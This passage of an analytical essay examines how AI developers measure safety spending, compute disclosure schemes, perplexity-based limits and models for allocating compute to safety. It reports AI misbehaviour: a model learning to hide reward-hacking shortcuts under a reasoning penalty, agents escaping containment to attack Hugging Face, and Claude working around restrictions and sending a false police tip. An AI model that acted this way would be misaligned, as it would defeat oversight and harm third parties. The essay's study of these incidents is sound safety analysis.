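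The benefit was also limited. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test. The new one would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal, which reduced that gain by about a sixth. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as the old one and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning. The added capability therefore outweighed the safety measure, and the model Moonshot released as safer is far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

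### Training that only looks effective

A mistake at Google shows that safety training can have effects the developer didn't intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

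Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone would have made the penalty appear to be working.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end as at the beginning. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

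In the weighted objective, J_safety stands for safe behavior, but a developer can only reward the behavior it manages to measure. If the measurement is flawed, a higher λ puts more pressure on the flaw. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Training favors breaking the rule whenever:

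gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a shortcut gains an agent 1 point, the penalty for a violation is 5 points, and a monitor catches 30% of violations. The expected penalty is 1.5 points, so the agent scores higher by obeying the rule. If it learns to hide its shortcuts so well that the monitor catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 points and the agent scores higher by cheating. The developer could raise the penalty to 20 points, but that also gives the agent more reason to hide violations, and cheating again scores higher once detection falls below 5%. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe. An agent might also learn to recognize safety training and obey the rules only during it.

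A developer in this position would measure a very low alignment tax. The safety score would rise and capability would hold steady, because the model would still take the shortcuts that helped it score well. A low tax is good news only if the model also does well on safety tests that were not used in its training and that use a different detection method. The experiments on small models mostly meet the first condition but are weaker on the second, since they largely rely on other AI models to judge whether an answer is safe.

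Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google gives up an easy way to train against bad intentions that the model states openly, but training is then less likely to teach the model to disguise its reasoning. The people and programs that monitor the model are therefore more likely to notice plans to cheat.

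## How to measure the resources that go to safety

Even a developer that loses almost no capability to safety training has to decide how much computing power, staff and time to give to safety work. Outsiders can rarely see these decisions. A company can make its safety effort look larger or smaller by changing what it counts as safety and which total it measures that effort against.

### Compute, staff, money and time

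Compute is the easiest resource to check, because a company already has to track which jobs run on its chips. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But some valuable safety research needs hardly any compute. Someone who spends a month finding a flaw in a safety test adds almost nothing to the share of the company's compute that goes to safety.

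The same is true of capability research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett still doubts that limits on compute alone would slow such progress much.

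A count of safety staff includes people whose work needs few chips. It gives a new graduate the same weight as the best researcher in the field. Many engineers also work on both safety and capability in the same week. AI agents make headcounts even less informative. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A safety team of 50 people with plenty of agents might therefore do more than a team of 100 without them.

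Measuring safety resources in money lets a company add salaries and chips together. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a safety budget also grows when salaries rise and shrinks when chips get cheaper, even if the team does the same work.

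Calendar time is most useful as a measure when a company delays a model or halts training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August. Time alone is a poor measure, though, because a company could have two people or two hundred testing the model during a six-week delay.

These resources also depend on one another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research labor and compute produce better AI software:

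progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If safety research worked the same way, doubling its compute without adding researchers would speed it up by 37%, while doubling both would make it twice as fast. The exponents describe capability research, so they are only a rough guide for safety research. But under this model, a company with many chips and few safety researchers can't make up for the shortage of researchers by giving them more chips.

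Safety's share of resources can also fall while the amount it receives grows. By one estimate (You), Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year. If a company's R&D compute grew at that rate, from 1,000 units to 4,000, while its safety share fell from 6% to 3%, its safety researchers would get 120 units instead of 60, but capability work would get 3,880 instead of 940. Judging whether safety is keeping up therefore requires both the share and the amount.

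### What Anthropic disclosed

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic published figures about its own development work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper describes three measurements: how much AI, rather than people, is building the next version of itself, how well Anthropic can oversee and intervene in the actions of AI agents on its systems, and how the company divides its compute.

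Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven R&D used about 12%. This could be consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work, because some research involves many decisions but little compute. The 6% and the 12% may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research.

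The share of R&D compute that goes to safety in a single week may not be representative. Suppose a company normally uses 1,000 units of R&D compute a week, 60 of them for safety. If it starts a large training run and borrows 500 units from outside R&D, its safety share falls from 6% to 4% without any cut to safety work. A company could therefore make its share look better by choosing which week to report. Publishing a figure every month would mostly solve this problem.

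The share also depends on which total it is measured against. R&D compute excludes serving customers, so the 6% probably leaves out the classifiers that screen customers' requests. Anthropic runs these classifiers all day, and they are among its most important safeguards.

The figure also comes from Anthropic alone. The company plans for embedded evaluators from several organizations to monitor measurements like these. It says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, and the July figure was measured while it was still racing.

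No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable share. The nearest figure from OpenAI is for a monitoring system it introduced for its riskiest work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Its share of OpenAI's total R&D compute depends on how much of the work is monitored. If OpenAI used 1,000 units of compute for R&D and monitored 400 of them, the system would need another 80, or 7.4% of the new total. If it monitored only 100, the system would need another 20, or 2%. The 20% figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic, whose figure is 6%.

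Outsiders can estimate some of the totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the computing power that five frontier developers use for research and for inference (running trained models). In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), data researcher Hannah Ritchie argues that companies should publish the compute they used to train each model and could do so immediately. Such figures would give a better idea of how fast capability work is growing, but finding out how much of the total goes to safety requires access to the company's own records.

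### How a verified disclosure would work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed plan for opening those records. It proposes Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, in which a company would regularly publish how it uses its compute and an independent auditor would check what it published.

The company would begin by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time, and the GPU-hours the job used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). An entry for a research job would also include the owner's name, the job's code and data, and pointers to any other jobs or agents it started. An entry for a customer's request would include the transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep that customer's data.

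Because some chips are much faster than others, the company would then convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. For example, if safety researchers use 100 old chips and capability researchers use 100 new ones that are three times as fast, safety gets half of the chip-hours but only a quarter of the computing power.

Next, people and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company would estimate how much of its compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with these figures for an imaginary company:

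| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% |

If all of the non-capability R&D is safety research, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4%. It could also divide by R&D compute alone:

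4 ÷ (64 + 4) = 5.9%

That is almost exactly Anthropic's figure, although the company in the example spends only 4% of its total compute this way. If it also counted the safeguard classifiers, it could report 8% of total compute, or 11% of the compute used for research and classifiers together. All four figures are for the same company in the same week, so a safety share is nearly useless for comparing companies unless its denominator is given.

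The disclosure itself might appear every two weeks. It would give the shares, the method, the conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in this category were really capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time:

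1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 2% of projects were mislabeled, a single sample would include a mislabeled project 45% of the time, but six independent samples over three months would include at least one 97% of the time. Readers would still have to detect the mislabeling from a short description that the company had written.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these statements where a false one would have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, then moving to financial disclosures or to regulation with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would start checking the numbers themselves if they could be liable for an error.

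An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method could reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

If that error means 6% of the company's total compute, an auditor could still easily confirm that a company had cut capability work from 66% of its compute to 20%, the kind of shift that Dean and Larsen have in mind. But the error would be larger than the entire 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. The plan is therefore much better suited to verifying a large slowdown than to comparing the shares of compute that companies devote to safety.

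A full account of a company's chips may also support other kinds of agreement. In the version of their proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) point out that a company could promise almost any safeguard, ignore it on some of its chips, and hide that compute. A full account would make this harder. They add that they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

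### What outside auditors can see and publish

Auditors will also depend on what a company lets them see and publish. In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up research there (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

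METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for anyone who wants to slow the race, but it means the public has to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence instead of Anthropic's.

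Researchers can also interpret the same data differently. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the real share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up the work. Auditing compute shares is easier, since the auditor only has to establish where the compute went, not what effect it had. The auditor still has to decide what each job was for.

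### Work that serves both safety and capability

It is often difficult to decide how much of a project to count as safety work. For example, a company might use 1,000 units of R&D compute, including 60 for research that is clearly about safety. Another 100 units go to a post-training run in which a tenth of the examples train the model to refuse dangerous requests and the rest train it to be useful. The company's safety share is 6% if it counts none of the run, 7% if it counts a tenth of it, and 16% if it counts all of it.

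Research can be hard to classify as safety or capability work because the same project may serve both. A tool for reading a model's internal workings might reveal that the model is deceiving its users, and it might also help engineers find out why a training run went wrong. Tests of whether a model can hack are essential for deciding which safeguards it needs, but they also give developers a score to improve.

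Dean and Larsen would count work as capability if it improves capability at all, even when it also improves safety. Under this rule, reinforcement learning from human feedback is capability work, and so are most of the methods AE Studio praises for having a negative alignment tax. If a company found a way to make its models both safer and more useful, that work would not count toward its non-capability share.

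In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue for erring on the side of counting too much as capability. They want a definition for limiting capability compute, and think exempting work that speeds up AI is far worse than restricting some work that doesn't. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability, but they stop short of that so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety and people outside the companies keep access to the models. They think how the definition treats work that needs little compute is unimportant, though Barnett's findings are a reason to worry about ideas that need little compute but have large effects.

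The rule makes sense for a limit, but it could distort research. A company close to its limit would have a reason to avoid safety methods that also make models more useful, even if those methods were the most promising. Without a limit, a company that wants to look responsible will instead define safety as broadly as it can. Publishing a separate figure for work that serves both purposes would let readers calculate safety's share with or without that work.

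A company that wants to hide capability work could describe an experiment on a better training method as a study of reliability. It could have a partner run the experiment on chips that don't appear in the company's log. It might also run the work through an account whose transcripts it doesn't keep, which would leave the auditor with a record of the chip-hours but not of what they produced. Serving customers can also contribute to capability work if the company trains its next model on their conversations, which is why Dean and Larsen list that use separately.

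Figures for safety resources can be wrong even if nobody lies. If safety projects get chips sooner, researchers will learn to emphasize the safety benefits of their work, and managers will have little reason to object. Dean and Larsen consider this a particular danger with outside compute and mislabeled research, and would require companies to state explicitly that they aren't using outside compute or mislabeling research.

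### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it created a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point. It was confusing what the 20% was a share of, and there was no public accounting of the compute provided.

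Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team the compute it promised and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had published no figures that could confirm or refute this.

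Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its compute would have shrunk as the company added more, because the 20% referred to what it had in July 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its computing capacity had grown at the same rate, it would have been 27 times as large after three years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only 0.7% of the total. The promise also didn't make clear whether the team would have a fifth of the 2023 chips throughout the four years or the equivalent of one year's use of that fifth spread over all four, which would be 5% of the 2023 capacity each year.

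A clearer pledge would have named a share of each quarter's R&D compute, defined what counted toward it, and committed OpenAI to publishing the result. Leike's team could then have pointed to a missed target within months instead of waiting for a journalist to discover it.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

To judge whether safety work is keeping up, people need to know how fast models are becoming more capable, as well as the share of resources that goes to safety. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to capability growth over several years, because models eventually score near the maximum.

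In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using a measure from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's abilities come from this stage, so companies should track how well the model has learned to predict. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers compare these probabilities with the text that actually follows:

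loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its average loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8. This means it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

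OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which seems tiny compared with the change in what the models can do. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

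The loss has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

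Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a basis for these limits because it accounts for improvements in training efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so a limit on compute becomes looser every year.

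### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, lists examples that set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

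| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which reasons at length before it answers, is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and still scores well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

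In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Capability rose about 52% as fast among reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models. If the most advanced private models followed the same pattern, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov gives a range of 35% to 75%, and is unsure whether the result would hold once companies had a strong reason to focus on the other methods.

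Kaplan also worries that companies could change the number without changing much else, by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Under a limit, a company would want its loss to look high. In the comments on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. For instance, it might omit the kind of code that appears in the test from pretraining and teach it later. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

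Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models each give the next word a 25% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to a common limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Companies could measure loss per character on the same private test set, though someone they all trust would have to keep it secret. For now, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

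Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". In the Google run with the misplaced penalty, for example, a model learned to hide its shortcuts. A limit meant to give safety researchers time could therefore lead developers to build models that are harder to oversee.

This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already suggested combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure, and METR's work at Anthropic showed how much experts can disagree about the research speedup. Perplexity would still give early warning, since a sudden drop shows that stronger models are probably on the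 way, even before anyone has finished training them.

### What spending can't show, and what measurement costs

None of these figures shows that a model is safe. A company can devote a fifth of its compute to safety research that fails, or to training that teaches its model to hide bad behavior. Some of the most important precautions also require few resources. Cutting off a test environment from the internet, an example of the control that Kapoor and Narayanan favor, uses almost no compute, so it would barely change the share of compute that a company devotes to safety.

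Spending a higher share of the budget on safety doesn't necessarily make a company safer, because a developer with more dangerous models may need to spend more to reach the same level of risk. Spending figures are more useful for detecting neglect than for comparing safety. If a company's safety share fell from 6% to 2% while its models improved twice as fast, its directors and regulators would have good reason to ask why, even before anything went wrong. To find out whether the spending worked, they would need evidence about the models, such as how often an agent breaks its user's rules in tests that it can't recognize as tests.

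Gathering that evidence takes time and compute. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead means that ten days of covered work take twelve. Logging compute probably takes much less of both, since companies already track their jobs, but sorting thousands of projects requires staff who understand them, and an auditor needs people with the same skills. Safety teams also want to hire these people.

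Publishing measurements can also reduce a company's lead. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none in return, but in this case Anthropic released its own curve only 12 days after OpenAI published.

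## How much safety work is enough and which compute should pay for it

A company that knew exactly how much compute, staff and time it spent on safety would still have to decide whether that was enough. The most direct evidence is how its models behave, and that evidence has recently been mixed.

### Falling audit scores and serious incidents

Encouragingly, misalignment scores on automated audits such as Petri fell during 2025. Jan Leike, whom Rinehart quotes, wrote afterwards that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable, and that "we have some solid evidence that we can manage these misalignments" as models grow.

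According to IFP, a Washington think tank, a group of unreleased OpenAI models escaped the closed environment they were running in in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Amodei adds that individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

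In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. But in one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it.

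The audits and the incidents can both be right, because they measure different things. In rough terms:

expected harm = failures per hour of work × hours of work × harm per failure

In a hypothetical example, better training cuts failures per hour by 80%, but the company runs its agents for ten times as many hours, so the number of failures doubles. If the agents have also become capable of doing three times as much damage when they fail, the expected harm is six times as large. An audit estimates only the failure rate, and only in situations the auditors thought to create. Petri's scenarios probably don't include anything like hundreds of agents cooperating for days.

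The incidents are limited evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how many hours of work they came from, and companies probably found more of them because they looked harder after July. OpenAI's agents were also taking hacking tests, which is not typical use. Still, the incidents show that current safety work does not reliably keep today's agents within bounds, and they are better evidence on that question than an average score.

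The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own cases don't show that companies spend too little on safety research. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, known controls would have stopped the break-in, and Anthropic responded to its cases by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. A company that doubled its research budget but kept that access open would have gained little. The stronger argument for more research is that the agents tried to get around their restrictions, because containment doesn't stop them from trying.

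### What doubling the safety share would cost

A company doesn't have to know how much safety work is enough to ask whether it should do more. Suppose it has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 6 for safety, like Anthropic in July, and 94 for capability. If it doubles the safety share to 12, capability work keeps 88. How much that slows progress depends on how strongly progress responds to compute:

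days needed for a year's progress = 365 × (94 ÷ 88)^ε

If progress rises with the square root of compute, ε is 0.5 and the year's progress takes 377 days, a delay of about 12 days. If progress rises in direct proportion to compute, ε is 1 and the delay is about 25 days. The model Tadepalli uses has an exponent of 0.45, which gives a delay of 11 days. For a company two months ahead of its nearest rival, 12 days is a fifth of the lead and 25 days is about two fifths.

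This illustration leaves out the growth of compute, which makes a large difference. With a fixed stock of chips, the company would fall another 12 or 25 days behind every year. If its total compute quadrupled each year, it would be back to 94 units of capability compute after about 17 days, and its total delay would never exceed those 17 days, whichever exponent is right. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But doubling the safety share once only reduces the amount of capability compute and does not change its growth rate.

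The calculation also leaves out staff. If the company moves its best engineers to safety along with the chips, capability progress slows by more than the loss of compute alone would slow it. The company may also have to postpone a large training run that no longer fits on the remaining chips, rather than do 94% of it.

The illustration's main limitation is that it leaves out the benefit of the extra six units. Losing twelve days is worthwhile if they prevent an accident like OpenAI's, but not if they produce nothing. The illustration also assumes that the compute must come from capability research, but the company could instead use some of the compute that serves its customers.

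### Whether customers or capability research should pay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a company could divide its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At what he calls full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, and better models make that research up to ten times as fast.

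During this period there is some chance each month, the hazard, that people permanently lose control of AI:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State risk comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, so it builds up over time. Step risk comes from training a more capable one, so it depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves total step risk unchanged, so in this risk model a slowdown increases total risk if it produces no new safety knowledge. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of risk. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge halves the hazard, since e^(−0.69) is about one half.

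Safety knowledge grows at a speed that depends on the safety share:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the usual learning therefore continues without any dedicated compute, for example because the company studies models it has already released. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster. Over a year, that adds roughly 76 days of safety research at the old speed. If the same relationship held for the company with 100 units, it would gain those 76 days in exchange for a delay of 12 to 25 days, which would be a good trade in most circumstances.

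Gan then asks how far a regulator could reduce the risk if customers could lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no advance in capability could come more than 12 months late. These are some of the results:

| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
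| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, shares set in twelve stages | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Timing matters more here than the source of the compute. Moving safety work to the beginning lowers the risk by almost seven points compared with holding the shares of compute constant, without delaying capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose less early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

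This conflicts with Scott Alexander's plan for careful companies to save their lead until the last possible moment. Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast, but that a month of safety research achieves as much at the start of the takeoff period as at the end. By his calculation, waiting could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. If AI helps safety researchers even half as much as he assumes it helps capability researchers, safety research would pass that threshold, and Alexander's timing might be right.

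#### The threshold

The last row of the table applies only if taking compute from capability research removes more danger, for each unit of service that customers lose, than taking it from customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service during the takeoff period but doesn't delay new models. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models, which also gives safety researchers more time before each advance. As a result, in Gan's baseline a unit of compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a unit from customers.

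How much service customers lose by waiting depends on what happens to the chips used for capability research when the takeoff period ends. If all of them can immediately serve customers, the customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%. Customers then lose a lot of service with each month of delay, and taking compute for safety work from capability research removes about a quarter less danger than taking it from customers, for the same loss of service. If none of the chips can be switched, perhaps because they were built for training, the customers' share stays at 45%. Customers then lose much less from delay, and taking the compute from capability research removes about a third more danger than taking it from customers, again for the same loss of service.

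According to Gan, the extra safety compute should come from customers' share if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff period. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

That line moves a long way depending on the exponent that separated 12 days from 25 and on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research at the start. If the exponent is below about 0.31, the compute for safety work should come from capability research, no matter how many of the freed chips customers can use later. If it is above about 0.85, the compute should come from customers, even if they can't use any of the freed chips. Once capability research's starting share passes 64%, a small cut to it delays progress so little that it is always the better source.

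Anthropic may already be past that point. Gan calculates from the prospectus for its share sale that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and the company says demand has usually exceeded supply. He concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research, not from customers whose access Anthropic already rations. But the 73% includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be under 64%. For OpenAI, Gan cites an estimate of about half in 2025, which would leave the answer open.

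As customers lose more compute, each further unit is worth more to them. Once the permitted loss of services reaches about 30%, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

#### What the percentages mean

These percentages rest on assumed starting risks, not measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the best customer-funded plan lowers it to 51%. Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%, which the best such plan lowers to 14%. Under these assumptions, a better division of compute removes almost half of the total hazard in both cases, but the remaining chance of catastrophe depends on the starting risk Gan chooses.

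The halving also depends partly on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. He set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. At that value, the usual 5% share halves the hazard about every eight months. He bases this choice on another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, but the group gave 40% as the risk under rules that require companies to show their models are safe. Gan chose to treat those rules as a pause.

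He also assumes that knowledge about today's models protects equally well against much stronger ones, and that the danger ends with the takeoff period because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. The second assumption is especially favorable, since in a variant where the danger continues, a plan with constant shares and the same limit on lost services leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. He represents rivals only as the 12-month deadline, so they can't respond to anything the company does.

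The model is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting risk. Even when the permitted loss of services is six times larger, the best plans still leave a risk of 14.5% to 21%, down from 75%. If the AI Futures Project is right about the danger, reallocating compute within one company isn't enough.

### A 15% cap on capability compute

Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project want to take the compute for safety work from capability research, and to take much more of it than most of Gan's plans would. They estimate that capping capability work at 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that recursive self-improvement could bring) by about a year.

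Safety research would get only a small part of the compute that capability research gave up. In the plan's example of a milder limit, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, seven to safeguard classifiers and seven to research that doesn't improve capability. Safety researchers would mainly gain time. Compute for customers would more than double, so the company could sell much of what it stopped using for research, which makes the plan more attractive commercially.

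Dean and Larsen describe the one-year figure as a rough estimate. A simple calculation, separate from theirs, helps to show why the delay might be about that long. Going from 66% to 15% divides capability compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, it takes about 13 months to get back to the original amount:

12 × ln(4.4) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 12.8 months

From then on, the company would always have the capability compute it would otherwise have had 13 months earlier. Its models would be somewhat less than 13 months behind, because it would keep what it had learned before the cap began. By Gan's equations, the same cut would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about nine months. If compute only doubled each year, the company would need more than two years to get back to its original amount of capability compute, so the same cap could delay progress much longer.

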